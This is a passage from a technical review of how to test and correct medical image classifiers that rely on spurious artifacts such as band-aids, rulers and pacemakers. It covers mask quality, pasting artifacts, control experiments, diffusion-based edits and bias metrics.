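RRR itself, rather than the accuracy of the masks, seems to have limited ResNet50. Even with true masks, the network's accuracy on images with the circle was 0.51, compared with 0.84 on clean images. A method that uses the artifact direction instead of a mask reached 0.76, so the network could learn to do better.

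Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, describe a weakness that might explain this. The derivative describes only tiny changes around one image, and in a deep network it can differ greatly between almost identical images. A network can therefore keep the penalty low on the training images and still be sensitive to the artifact. Their variant penalises the largest derivative found when the masked pixels vary within a small range. They report 20 percent fewer misclassifications than with earlier methods, and good results with masks for only a fifth of the training images. They also conclude that the quality of the masks matters more than their number, which fits the ResNet50 results better than the VGG16 ones.

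### Why cutting and pasting needs a better mask

RRR needs a mask that covers the pixels the network is sensitive to, but a transplant needs one that covers the whole artifact and nothing else, because the masked pixels are pasted into a new image.

If a developer cut out the black circle with the 10-pixel ring, about half of the cut-out would be a strip of skin from the original photograph, and the rest would be a thin black band with a new outer edge that no training image contained. If the classifier's answer changed, the cause could be the band, the skin or the new edge. If the answer didn't change, the classifier might still react to a full black frame.

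Missing pixels and extra pixels both lower a mask's IoU, but they affect a transplant differently. A mask with an IoU of 0.68 might contain 68 percent of a timestamp and no background, which leaves gaps in the pasted text. It might also contain the whole timestamp plus 47 percent more pixels, possibly including diseased tissue. The second error is worse because it can transfer evidence for the diagnosis, so it makes sense to report the two separately.

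*CAMEO* (2026) describes a related problem in a system that derives masks of skin lesions from heatmaps and uses them to make additional training images. The heatmaps consistently highlighted a ruler in the upper right corner, and any error in a mask carries over into every image made with it. The system therefore discards the outer 20 percent of the image, removes specks, fills small gaps and keeps only the largest connected piece. These steps suit a mole, which is usually one blob near the middle. Keeping only the largest piece might reduce the mask of a ruler to a single tick mark, and discarding the margin would remove most of the mask of a dark frame.

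### Measurements on real artifacts

For band-aids, rulers, pacemakers and insertion tubes, Pahde and colleagues show example masks but report no IoU, because they have no true outlines to compare the masks with. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) observe that most studies that use heatmaps to investigate shortcuts are likewise qualitative and examine images one at a time.

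Without true outlines, the evaluation can become circular. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues used automatic masks to train networks to ignore band-aids, to cut out band-aids for the test images, and to measure how much of the heatmap lay on them. With RRR, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network on images with pasted band-aids rose from 71.5 to 74.4 percent, and the share of the heatmap on the band-aid fell from 45.5 to 14.3 percent. But if the masks consistently missed part of the band-aid, the network could still be using that part without the evaluation showing it, because training wouldn't penalise its use, the pasted band-aids would lack it, and the measured share wouldn't count it.

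Some researchers use outlines of the legitimate object instead, which are easier to find. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) finds that regions linked to shortcuts overlap less with outlines of birds and lungs than regions linked to the task do. This shows that the shortcut regions lie mostly outside the bird or lung, but not that they match the artifact.

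True masks of real artifacts are scarce even for skin images. *OASIS* (Sizikova, Saharkhiz and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier datasets of artifacts in skin photographs. Only two, with 306 and 500 images, include pixel masks of artifacts that were already in the photographs, and both cover only hair. The researchers built a simulator that renders artificial skin with hair, rulers, dark frames and calibration charts. Its masks are exact because the software places each object itself. However, it adds rulers and frames only when the lesion is small, so these images leave out the difficult cases in which an artifact covers the lesion.

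The masks that Wegley and colleagues made for ISIC2019 come closest to filling the gap. They cover 9,187 images with vignetting, 3,445 with rulers and 621 with ink. Annotators drew the ink masks by hand and made the vignetting masks by fitting a circle to the unaffected part of each image, so the mask includes the whole dark area. Researchers could use the vignetting masks to check whether heatmaps of natural dark frames also follow only the edge, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison yet.

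The ruler masks are less suitable as a standard because ChimeraNet produced them, with manual corrections where necessary, and each file combines rulers with hair. The collection has no masks for band-aids. To measure how accurate the masks are for a particular artifact, a developer will probably have to outline it by hand in a few dozen images.

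## Transplanting an artifact onto clean images

Once a developer has a mask, the transplant itself takes one line of arithmetic. Let $d$ be the donor, an image that contains the artifact. Let $x$ be a clean image of the same size, and let $m$ be the artifact mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The new image is

$$x' = m \circ d + (1 - m) \circ x ,$$

where $\circ$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1, the new image has the donor's pixel, and where the mask is 0, it keeps the clean image's pixel. Where a soft mask has the value 0.5, a band-aid pixel with a brightness of 200 over skin with a brightness of 120 becomes 160. The developer then runs the classifier on $x$ and $x'$ and compares the outputs.

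The two images are identical outside the mask, so any change in the output must come from the pixels inside it. But the mask may include more than the artifact, and the paste may have covered something important.

### Donors, positions, edges and recipients

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues cut real artifacts, such as band-aids, out of randomly chosen images and paste them into the test images. Choosing the source images at random provides band-aids of many colours and sizes. If every band-aid came from the same image, the test would show only how the classifier reacts to that one, no matter how many clean images received it. The text they insert needs no source image because software can write it on every test image.

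In ISIC2019, band-aids appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a random band-aid donor is usually a benign image. If the mask includes anything besides the band-aid, the extra pixels usually come from the same class that the band-aid is expected to make the classifier predict. A developer can avoid this by taking half the donors from each class, if both contain enough images with the artifact.

The formula puts the artifact wherever it was in the donor. That is right for a timestamp or a dark frame, which belongs in a fixed place, but a band-aid might land in the middle of the new image's mole. To move it by $s$ pixels, the developer shifts the donor and the mask together:

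$$x'_p = m_{p-s} \, d_{p-s} + (1 - m_{p-s}) \, x_p .$$

*Reveal to Revise* doesn't specify where the real artifacts go or how their edges are treated.

An artifact's size can matter as much as its position. The apparent size of the "L" marker on hand X-rays indicates the child's age, so just adding an "L" might not affect the classifier much. A more informative test would be to replace the existing "L" on one X-ray with a larger one and then a smaller one, and see whether the estimated age falls with the larger "L" and rises with the smaller one.

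A binary mask produces a hard edge. Blurring the mask by a few pixels makes the transition gradual, but it also mixes in some of the donor's skin just outside the outline and makes the artifact partly transparent just inside it.

The developer also has to decide which classes receive the artifact. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues insert it into test images from all classes. A single accuracy figure can then be misleading, because a band-aid that pushes the classifier towards "benign" raises its accuracy on benign images. Suppose a test set has 800 benign and 200 malignant images, and the classifier gets 85 percent of each right. With a band-aid on every image, it gets 95 percent of the benign images and 60 percent of the malignant ones right. Overall accuracy rises from 85 to 88 percent, although the classifier misses 50 more cancers. Reporting accuracy separately for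 each class avoids this problem.

### When the paste covers the lesion

Pahde and colleagues acknowledge that a pasted artifact may overlap clinically informative features, which makes accuracy on the altered images less comparable with accuracy on the originals. Their VGG-16 network was 80.1 percent accurate on the original images and 71.5 percent accurate on images with pasted band-aids. Some of this drop may have come from band-aids hiding moles, but it's impossible to tell how much from these two figures alone.

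For band-aids, this confound looks the same as the shortcut. Covering a malignant mole hides the evidence of malignancy, so the score for "benign" may rise even if the classifier has learned nothing about band-aids. For rulers, which tend to appear with malignant lesions, covering the mole would lower the score for "malignant" while the shortcut would raise it, so the test could miss a real shortcut.

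One control is to paste an equally shaped patch of plain skin, from an image $k$, in the same position. The patch hides exactly the same part of the mole as the band-aid did. If $f$ is the classifier's score for "benign", the effect of the band-aid itself is then roughly

$$\Delta = f\bigl(m \circ d + (1 - m) \circ x\bigr) - f\bigl(m \circ k + (1 - m) \circ x\bigr) .$$

Another control is to paste both the band-aid and the skin patch away from the mole. *Reveal to Revise* describes neither this control nor the previous one. Both are suggestions, not established practice, as are the controls below unless a source is named.

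The following scores for "benign" are invented. They stand for the average over a set of malignant images.

| Pasted | Over the mole | Beside the mole |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Plain skin | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Band-aid | 0.70 | 0.50 |

A developer who only pasted band-aids over moles would see a rise of 0.50. Pasting plain skin over the moles causes half of that rise, so the band-aid accounts for the other 0.25, which is close to the 0.28 measured beside the mole. If the band-aid beside the mole had scored 0.22, the same as plain skin, there would be little reason to suspect a shortcut.

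Pasting an artifact beside a mole requires knowing where the mole is, and some moles fill the whole frame, leaving no room for the artifact. Leaving those images out is reasonable, but the result then applies only to smaller moles.

### Skin that comes along and parts that stay behind

If the mask is too large, the cut-out includes a strip of the donor's skin. The strip may have a different skin tone or a colour cast from another camera, or even include the edge of a benign mole. A skin patch from elsewhere in the clean image controls only for covering the mole, while a patch cut from the skin near the band-aid in the donor photograph also controls for the donor's camera, lighting and skin tone.

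The developer can also test the strip alone. To do this, they enlarge the mask by five pixels on each side, subtract the original mask, and paste the ring that remains. If the original mask covered the whole band-aid, the ring contains only skin and should have almost no effect.

Using many donors averages out the peculiarities of any one of them. With one donor and 200 clean images, a developer gets 200 measurements but tests only one band-aid. Pasting 20 band-aids onto 10 images each takes no more computation and shows how much the effect varies between band-aids. If the effect is large for vivid band-aids and absent for beige ones, for example, the classifier may be using the colour. Averaging doesn't remove bias in the choice of donors, though, such as most of them being benign.

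A mask that misses part of the artifact can instead hide the classifier's reliance on it. The classifier might react to a whole ruler but not to a few disconnected tick marks, so a paste with no effect doesn't show that the classifier ignores rulers. A positive result is less affected, because if a fragment changes the answer in a way that plain skin doesn't, the classifier uses at least what is in the fragment.

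A developer could check whether a mask is too small by enlarging it step by step and seeing whether the effect keeps growing. The ring test shows whether the growth comes from more of the artifact or from more of the donor's skin. The developer could also compare the new image's bias score with the scores of images that really contain the artifact. A much lower score suggests that the transplant left out part of the artifact. This comparison needs an artifact direction from a different network, or at least a different layer, because the original direction can't detect parts of the artifact that it missed when it produced the mask.

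### Edges that create evidence

The idea that a mask can itself influence a classifier goes back to work on explaining classifiers by hiding parts of an image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, trained a network to find the region a classifier needs to recognise an object. They point out that every way of hiding the rest of the image adds new evidence. For instance, a green patch may suggest grass and so raise the score of classes that often appear on grass, such as "giraffe".

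The shape of a mask alone can change a classifier's output. In one example, a classifier confidently recognises a tabby cat until a specially generated mask makes changes to the picture that people can hardly see. Such masks can arise when software adjusts a mask until the classifier's score changes, because the software may find a pattern that disrupts the classifier instead of the region that matters to the classification.

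Dabkowski and Gal reduce the problem in two ways. First, they combine the image with an alternative image, using the same formula as a transplant. Half the time the alternative is a heavily blurred copy of the original, and otherwise it is a random colour with added noise, so the masking network can't adapt to one kind of filling. Second, they penalise abrupt changes between neighbouring values of the mask:

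$$TV(m) = \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i,j+1})^2 + \sum_{i,j} (m_{i,j} - m_{i+1,j})^2 .$$

A single step from 0 to 1 adds 1 to this penalty. Four steps of 0.25 add only 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, so the penalty favours soft edges.

An artifact mask made from a bias score is less risky, because nobody adjusted it to change the diagnosis. However, a thresholded heatmap can have a ragged outline and isolated specks, and the sharp border of a cut-out may look unlike anything in the training images. A skin patch pasted with the same mask has the same outline, so subtracting its effect removes part of this problem, but not all of it, because brightness usually changes less from skin to skin than from skin to band-aid.

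A real band-aid also has a sharp edge, which the classifier may use to detect it, so blurring the edge can remove a real cue. The simplest approach is to run the test with both hard and blended edges. If the results agree, the edge probably isn't responsible. If only the hard-edged version has an effect, the developer can't tell whether the classifier reacts to the band-aid's own edge or to the edge left by cutting it out.

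### Taking the artifact out again

The reverse test removes the artifact from images that have it. The formula is the same, except that the image with the artifact now receives the paste and plain skin fills the hole:

$$d' = m \circ k + (1 - m) \circ d .$$

The researchers who discovered the horse watermark both removed it from horse photographs and pasted it onto an image of a car. Removal has a clear advantage for a band-aid beside a mole, because the mole stays visible. Its drawback is that the gap must be filled without knowing what was under the band-aid, so the filling may not match its surroundings.

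Both tests are worth doing because their errors differ. If any disturbance of the image raised the score for "benign", then inserting a band-aid and removing one would both raise it. If the score instead rises with insertion and falls with removal, the result is much harder to explain unless the classifier uses the band-aid as a shortcut.

When the artifact lies along the margin, a developer can crop it off instead of filling it in. Achtibat and colleagues did this with a black border 9 pixels wide around images 224 pixels wide. They had trained one network with the border only on images from 30 randomly chosen classes, and another with the border on every image. Cropping the border off lowered the score for the class in question by an average of 31.2 percent in the first network and 0.3 percent in the second. These figures cover only the images shown to participants in a user study, so they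 may not be typical.

The second network is a good control because its training images had the same border, but the border didn't predict any class. Its small reaction therefore indicates that cropping by itself has little effect. A developer could test pasted band-aids the same way by training a reference network on data in which band-aids are equally common in every class, then giving both networks the same altered images. A reference network trained without any band-aids would be a worse control, since it might react strangely to an object that wasn't in its training data. Training either kind of reference network requires the original training data, so this isn't an option for someone testing a classifier they bought.

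### Blending in a band-aid by degrees

A paste compares two states, with and without the artifact. Achtibat and colleagues also tested the states in between, using a VGG-16 network trained on ISIC2019. They worked on the activations in one of the network's layers instead of the pixels. If $Z_x$ holds the activations for a clean image at every position, $Z_d$ those for an image with a band-aid, and $m$ the mask of the band-aid, the blended activations are

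$$Z(\alpha) = Z_x + \alpha \, m \circ (Z_d - Z_x) .$$

With $\alpha = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\alpha = 1$ the band-aid's activations replace the originals inside the mask. This is the transplant formula with $\alpha m$ as a soft mask.

The researchers inserted band-aids at the last convolutional layer into 160 randomly chosen images that had none. As $\alpha$ increased, the average score rose most for ordinary moles, a benign class, and fell most for melanoma. In some images, this changed the classifier's prediction. Neurons that respond to band-aids also became more relevant, which suggests that the change reached the output through them.

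They then took 25 images that contained a band-aid and gradually replaced the band-aid's activations with the average activations from a photograph showing only plain skin. The score for ordinary moles fell, and the band-aid neurons lost relevance.

Transplanting activations can carry over information about the donor's mole, even if the mask fits the band-aid perfectly. Each position in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 combines information from a square up to 196 pixels wide, in an image only 224 pixels wide, so the activations at the band-aid's position can also contain information about the mole. This is a more severe form of the problem of the donor's skin, and inspecting the mask would not reveal it.

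Achtibat and colleagues repeated the insertion at earlier layers and found a similar effect. At the first layer, each position depends on only 3 × 3 pixels, so copying activations is almost the same as pasting pixels, and information from the donor's mole can't explain the result. The effect could still come from covering the mole in the clean image, because the researchers don't describe inserting plain skin into clean images for comparison. The removal experiment doesn't have that problem, so it is more convincing. However, averaged skin activations have less texture than real skin, which might slightly affect the score.

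The gradual version is most useful to a developer for finding how much of an artifact it takes to change a classifier's answer. The same method works on pixels, where $\alpha = 0.5$ gives a half-transparent band-aid. Intermediate values are more realistic for ink and watermarks, which can be faint or faded, than for band-aids, which are never half-transparent.

### Photographing the same lesion with and without ink

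Putting the artifact on the patient avoids masks and cut edges completely. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (Winkler, Fink and colleagues, 2019) compared images of the same lesions with and without gentian violet, the ink surgeons use to mark skin. It used three image sets of 130 lesions each, all moles or melanomas. The classifier was a neural network approved as a medical device in Europe.

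Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019) reports that the ink raised the melanoma scores of benign moles and significantly reduced the network's specificity, the share of benign lesions that it correctly calls benign. The shortcut was therefore present in a product that doctors could use, as well as in networks trained for experiments, and its likely effect was false alarms.

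The direction fits the link between skin markers and malignant lesions in ISIC2019. The test needs only the network's scores, without access to its activations or the training data.

Ink on real skin follows the skin's texture, runs into its creases and reflects light as ink should. No paste reproduces this perfectly. Two photographs of one mole are never identical, though. The angle, the lighting or the pressure of the instrument on the skin may change between them. A third photograph, taken without ink, would show how much the score varies from one exposure to the next. (This control is a suggestion as well.)

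The bigger limitation is that someone has to be with the patient, so the method can't use the tens of thousands of images already in a collection like ISIC2019. It suits ink, rulers and band-aids, which a nurse can put on and take off, but not implants such as pacemakers.

### Adding and removing artifacts with a diffusion model

Pacemakers are also difficult to paste. Their wires run across the chest and into the heart, and on an X-ray the anatomy remains partly visible around and through them. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* that earlier tests used markings and coloured patches, which are easier to add or remove. They generate the altered image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images.

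Their method, FastDiME, works as follows when it removes a pacemaker:

1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the X-ray, so that the details blur but the overall picture survives.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps. At each step, adjust the image so that a separate pacemaker detector becomes more confident that there is no pacemaker, with penalties for moving too far from the original.
3. After some initial steps, compare the emerging image with the original, mark the pixels that differ enough, and restore all the others.

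The detector in the second step works poorly on noisy images. An earlier method, DiME, therefore generated a complete clean image at every step, which made the total work grow with the square of the number of steps. FastDiME estimates the clean image directly. If $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\bar\epsilon$ the model's estimate of the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ a known number that describes how much of the original remains, the estimate is

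$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t} \; \bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}} .$$

Suppose a pixel's value is 0.5, the noise is 1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. If the model estimates the noise correctly, the formula returns (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If it estimates 0.9, the result is 0.575, which is still close to 0.5. Weng and colleagues report that FastDiME is 20 times faster than comparable methods.

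The third step is a transplant. With $x_0$ for the original and $M_t$ for the mask at step $t$, the restored image is

$$\bar{x}'_t = M_t \circ \bar{x}_t + (1 - M_t) \circ x_0 ,$$

so the generated image acts as the donor. An earlier approach confined the changes in a separate step after the editing had finished. The detector no longer guided the image at that point, so in principle a pacemaker could come back. Applying the mask during the editing avoids this.

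The editing software does not use the classifier under test. If it did, it might find invisible changes that fool the classifier, like the mask that hid the tabby cat, and the result would not show how pacemakers affect the classifier.

To check that the method can measure a classifier's reliance on an artifact, Weng and colleagues propose training classifiers on three datasets, in which 100, 75 and 50 percent of the images with the condition also contain the artifact. The 50 percent dataset is balanced. They then use FastDiME to add or remove the artifact in a balanced set of test images and measure how much each classifier's confidence changes. If confidence changes more in the classifiers trained on more biased data, this indicates a shortcut. They apply the method to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays, rulers in skin images, and smiles in photographs of faces, where the task is to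 judge age.

The main risk is that the diffusion model changes more than the artifact. Pacemakers and enlarged hearts often occur together in CheXpert, so a pacemaker detector may have learned to use heart size. The software could then make the detector more confident that there is no pacemaker by both erasing the pacemaker and shrinking the heart. The mask may not prevent this, because the software derives it from whatever has changed, which includes the heart if it changes enough. Faces have a similar problem, because a smile creases the skin around the eyes, and those creases may be legitimate evidence of age.

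Comparing three classifiers helps distinguish a shortcut from the effect of an unintended change to the heart. A classifier trained on balanced data probably relies more on the heart, so shrinking the heart should affect its score more than the score of a classifier that relies on pacemakers. A shortcut would produce the opposite pattern. A developer with only one finished classifier can't make this comparison. If its score for an enlarged heart falls after the edit, the cause could be either the change to the pacemaker or the change to the heart.

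A developer could add some checks that are not part of the published method. A radiologist could measure the width of the heart before and after each edit, without knowing which image is the original. The developer could also run the same process without the detector's guidance, so that the model still adds and removes noise but nothing steers it toward removing the pacemaker. Any change in the classifier's score would then come from the reconstruction itself. Inspecting the final masks would catch edits that spread far beyond the pacemaker, but slight changes to the texture of the lungs could be as hard to notice as raised brightness was in the search for unknown artifacts.

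## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the artifact

A transplant gives the developer two outputs for every test image, one without the artifact and one with it. The developer has to reduce these outputs to a few numbers to compare networks or check whether retraining helped. Accuracy and the false positive rate come directly from the classifier's predictions. Artifact relevance and the TCAV score describe what happens inside the network when the artifact is present.

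### What each measure counts

The fall in accuracy is the drop in the share of correct answers between the clean images and the altered ones. Where some classes are much larger than others, researchers often report F1 as well. For a single class, precision $P$ is the share of images assigned to the class that belong to it, and recall $R$ is the share of the class's own images that the classifier finds. F1 combines them:

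$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} .$$

A plain average of F1 over all classes gives a rare class as much weight as a common one.

Unlike the previous two numbers, the false positive rate shows which wrong answers the classifier gives. It is the share of images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the class that the artifact accompanies in the training data. If black circles accompany melanoma and the classifier has learned the shortcut, it will classify harmless moles with a black circle as melanomas, and this rate will rise.

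Artifact relevance is the share of a heatmap's total score that lies inside the artifact mask. The heatmap explains the classifier's answer, not the bias score. In the two-pixel network used to explain LRP, the band-aid pixel received 5 of the 8 points for "benign", so the artifact relevance is 62.5 percent. Raised brightness has no mask, so its artifact relevance can't be calculated.

The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses an artifact direction $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a mask. Let $\tilde f$ be the part of the network that turns a layer's activations into an output. The sensitivity of that output to the artifact is

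$$S(x) = \nabla_{\mathbf{a}} \tilde f(\mathbf{a}(x)) \cdot \mathbf{h} ,$$

which is how fast the output rises when the activations move a tiny step along the direction. The TCAV score is the share of artifact images for which $S(x)$ is positive. With sensitivities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, it is 0.75.

If the direction has no consistent effect, the output should rise about as often as it falls, so TCAV should be near 0.5. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues therefore report the distance from that value, $\Delta\text{TCAV} = |\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$, where 0 means no measured reliance and 0.5 is the maximum. The score does not depend on the size of the effect. If all four sensitivities were a thousand times smaller, TCAV would still be 0.75.

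### Results for band-aids, text, circles and timestamps

In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues pasted real band-aids onto ISIC2019 test images. They also wrote "Clever Hans" on 10 percent of the melanoma images, trained a second set of networks, and then wrote the same words on every test image. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Network | F1, band-aids pasted | Relevance, band-aid | F1, text inserted | Relevance, text |
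|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.9 → 59.7 | 45.5 | 79.0 → 7.7 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 79.1 → 68.2 | 33.1 | 82.1 → 39.0 | 37.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 81.8 → 72.2 | 45.6 | 84.7 → 38.8 | 63.9 |

The text nearly destroyed VGG-16's performance, although only a tenth of the melanoma images in the training set contained it. Band-aids harmed all three networks much less.

The same paper reports that pasting "L" markers onto hand X-rays lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 78.6 to 62.2 percent. The letter's size is the clue to the child's age, so the artifact isn't tied to a single age band, and a false positive rate for one band would miss much of its effect.

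Pahde and colleagues later ran the test with the inserted black circle and timestamp. The false positive rate in the table is for melanoma in the first three rows and for disease in the others.

| Network and artifact | Accuracy | False positive rate | Artifact relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, circle | 0.85 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.88 | 0.45 |
| ResNet50, circle | 0.87 → 0.28 | 0.02 → 0.85 | 0.55 |
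| Vision transformer, circle | 0.81 → 0.27 | 0.04 → 0.85 | 0.16 |
| VGG16, timestamp | 0.97 → 0.68 | 0.02 → 0.39 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50, timestamp | 0.97 → 0.60 | 0.02 → 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.21 |

(The relevance figures come from the same networks after some further training without any correction, which changed their accuracy by at most two points.)

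ResNet50 misclassifies 2 percent of non-melanoma lesions as melanoma when the images have no circles, and 85 percent when every image has one.

The electrocardiogram network shows why accuracy alone isn't enough. Static noise raised its false positive rate to 43 percent but lowered its accuracy only from 0.96 to 0.94, a change that a developer looking only at accuracy would probably have dismissed. The figures are consistent if the accuracy is an average over separate yes-or-no answers for 23 conditions. Getting one of those 23 answers wrong in an extra 43 percent of cases would lower the average by about two points.

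### How low accuracy can go

A classifier that relied entirely on the circle would label every image containing one "melanoma". It would still be right about the melanomas, so its accuracy on the altered images would equal the share of melanomas in the test set. A classifier's accuracy on these images should therefore be compared with that share rather than with zero.

By the dataset's published class counts, 4,522 of the 25,331 images in ISIC2019 (17.9 percent) are melanomas, and a random test set should have roughly the same share. A classifier that labeled every image melanoma would therefore be about 18 percent accurate. ResNet50's accuracy of 28 percent is only ten points higher, and VGG-16's accuracy on images with the inserted text was 19.1 percent, almost the same as this baseline.

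F1 also has a floor. A classifier that always answers "melanoma" has a precision of 0.179 and a recall of 1 for that class, so its F1 for melanoma is 0.30. Its F1 is zero for the other seven classes, so the plain average over all eight is 3.8 percent. If *Reveal to Revise* averages F1 this way, VGG-16's 7.7 percent is also close to the floor.

The floor depends on the artifact's class. Band-aids in ISIC2019 appear only beside ordinary moles, which make up 12,875 images, or 50.8 percent. A classifier that obeyed band-aids completely would still be right half the time. To compare artifacts from different classes, a developer can divide the fall by the largest fall that obedience could cause:

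$$\frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{altered}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - p} ,$$

where $A$ is accuracy and $p$ is the share of the artifact's class. The literature discussed here doesn't report this ratio, but it is easy to compute from the published figures.

| VGG-16 | Accuracy | Fall in points | Floor | Share of the possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | 86.9 → 19.1 | 67.8 | 17.9 | 98% |
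| Pasted band-aids | 80.1 → 71.5 | 8.6 | 50.8 | 29% |

The raw fall is eight times larger for the text than for the band-aids, but a little over three times larger after this adjustment. Band-aids are still the weaker influence, but the raw figures exaggerate the difference.

If 80 percent of the test images belong to the artifact's class, a classifier that predicts that class whenever the artifact is present would still be 80 percent accurate after the artifact is added to every image. If its accuracy was 85 percent before, it would lose only five points. The false positive rate avoids this problem because it is calculated only on images from other classes.

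### From a fall in accuracy to a shortcut

It is tempting to go straight from "accuracy fell" to "the classifier uses the artifact". That argument needs four premises:

1. The altered images differ from the clean ones only by the artifact.
2. The artifact doesn't cover the evidence that the classifier needs.
3. A network that had never learned the correlation would cope with the altered images.
4. The new errors go to the artifact's class.

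The problems with masks and pasted edges can make the first premise false. If one of the other three is false, the drop in accuracy has a different explanation, and a developer can tell these explanations apart by looking at more than the overall accuracy. The last column of this table refers to a reference network trained on data in which the artifact doesn't predict any class.

| Explanation for the fall | Images from other classes | Images already in the artifact's class | Reference network |
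|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the artifact | Move to the artifact's class | Stay there | Hardly changes |
| The artifact hides evidence | Move to various classes | Also lose accuracy | Loses about as much |
| Odd-looking images happen to resemble that class to the network | Move to the artifact's class | Stay there | Moves as well |

With the circle present, nearly all of the classifier's errors are predictions of melanoma. If the circle caused errors mainly by hiding parts of the lesion, they should spread over the eight classes, so the false positive rates count against that explanation.

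If ResNet50 uses the circle as a shortcut for melanoma, it should still recognise most melanomas that have a circle on them. The published figures also allow a rough check of this. Of every 1,000 test images, 179 are melanomas. ResNet50 labels 85 percent of the other 821 images as melanomas, so it classifies at most 123 of them correctly. It classifies 280 images correctly in total, so at least 157 of these must be melanomas. This means it recognises at least 88 percent of the melanomas, or 83 percent if the rounding in the published figures is as unfavourable as possible.

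An image that is merely unusual for the network would produce the same two results, so the reference network is still necessary. Adebayo and colleagues had such networks in their study of hospital tags. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on ISIC2019 without the inserted circles, but they don't report how these networks perform when the circles are added. The circle and timestamp results lack this control.

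Networks that were corrected afterwards offer a partial check on whether the pasted artifact lowers scores by hiding evidence. After correction, ResNet50 scored 0.86 on clean images and 0.76 on images with circles, so enough of each lesion must remain visible for a network to do well. Hidden evidence might explain this ten-point loss, but hardly the 59 points that the original network lost. With the timestamp, the best corrected versions of VGG16 and ResNet50 lose only one point. Both results show that enough evidence remains in the image, but they don't fully rule out that the uncorrected network reacted oddly to circles.

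The same comparison is much less reassuring for band-aids. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell when Pahde and colleagues pasted band-aids onto the test images. "Best corrected" is the correction method with the smallest fall.

| Network | Uncorrected | Best corrected |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 4.5 |

Most of EfficientNet's fall remains after the correction. Either the network still uses band-aids, or the pasted band-aids cause about four points of the fall by covering moles, and these figures don't show which. A fall of five points is therefore weak evidence that EfficientNet had learned the shortcut before the correction.

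Skin markers and rulers raise the same doubt. When the researchers retrained VGG-16 in three rounds to ignore skin markers, band-aids and rulers, artifact relevance fell for all three, including from 45.5 to 15.7 percent for band-aids and from 24.2 to 8.5 percent for rulers. F1 on the altered images rose by only one to four points and remained at least ten points below its value on the original images. The remaining gap could well come from the pasting. The plain-skin control would settle this with little extra work.

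### When the measures disagree

Correcting a network often fails to improve every measure, as the following results show. Arrows point from the value before correction to the value after it, and the second column covers test images with the artifact.

| Network, artifact, correction | Performance with the artifact | Artifact relevance | TCAV measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, text, a-ClArC | F1 38.8 → 72.4 | 63.9% → 65.6% | Not reported |
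| Vision transformer, circle, RR-ClArC | Accuracy 0.27 → 0.31 | 0.16 → 0.14 | Sensitivity 1.47 → 0.00 |
| Vision transformer, timestamp, RR-ClArC | Accuracy 0.42 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.21 | Sensitivity 0.45 → 0.00 |
| VGG16, timestamp, RRR with true masks | Accuracy 0.67 → 0.96 | 0.26 → 0.06 | ΔTCAV 0.34 → 0.30 |
| ResNet50, circle, RRR with true masks | Accuracy 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.55 → 0.53 | ΔTCAV 0.17 → 0.19 |
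| Electrocardiogram network, static noise, P-ClArC | False positive rate 0.43 → 0.02 | 0.48 → 0.28 | ΔTCAV 0.06 → 0.10 |

ClArC (class artifact compensation) is a family of methods that use an artifact direction. a-ClArC adds the direction to the activations of all images during fine-tuning, so the network has to learn to classify them correctly with the artifact always present. P-ClArC removes the direction from the activations when the network is in use. RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the direction.

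In the first row, the text no longer misleads EfficientNet very often, but two thirds of the heatmap's score still falls on the text. Pahde and colleagues suggest that ClArC methods encourage the network to develop other strategies rather than directly penalising its use of the artifact.

A heatmap can still highlight an artifact that no longer determines the prediction. Suppose the lesion contributes 1 point to "melanoma" and 4 points to "ordinary mole", and the text adds 6 points to "melanoma" only. The network predicts "melanoma" by 7 to 4. Now suppose retraining makes the text add 6 points to both classes. The network then predicts "ordinary mole" by 10 to 7, which is the same class it would predict without the text. But 6 of the 10 points for that class come from the text, so the artifact relevance is 60 percent. Nobody has shown that this happened in EfficientNet, but it would produce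 the published pattern.

For the vision transformer, by contrast, the correction was perfect by the sensitivity measure, but it barely improved accuracy on images with the circle and didn't change accuracy on images with the timestamp.

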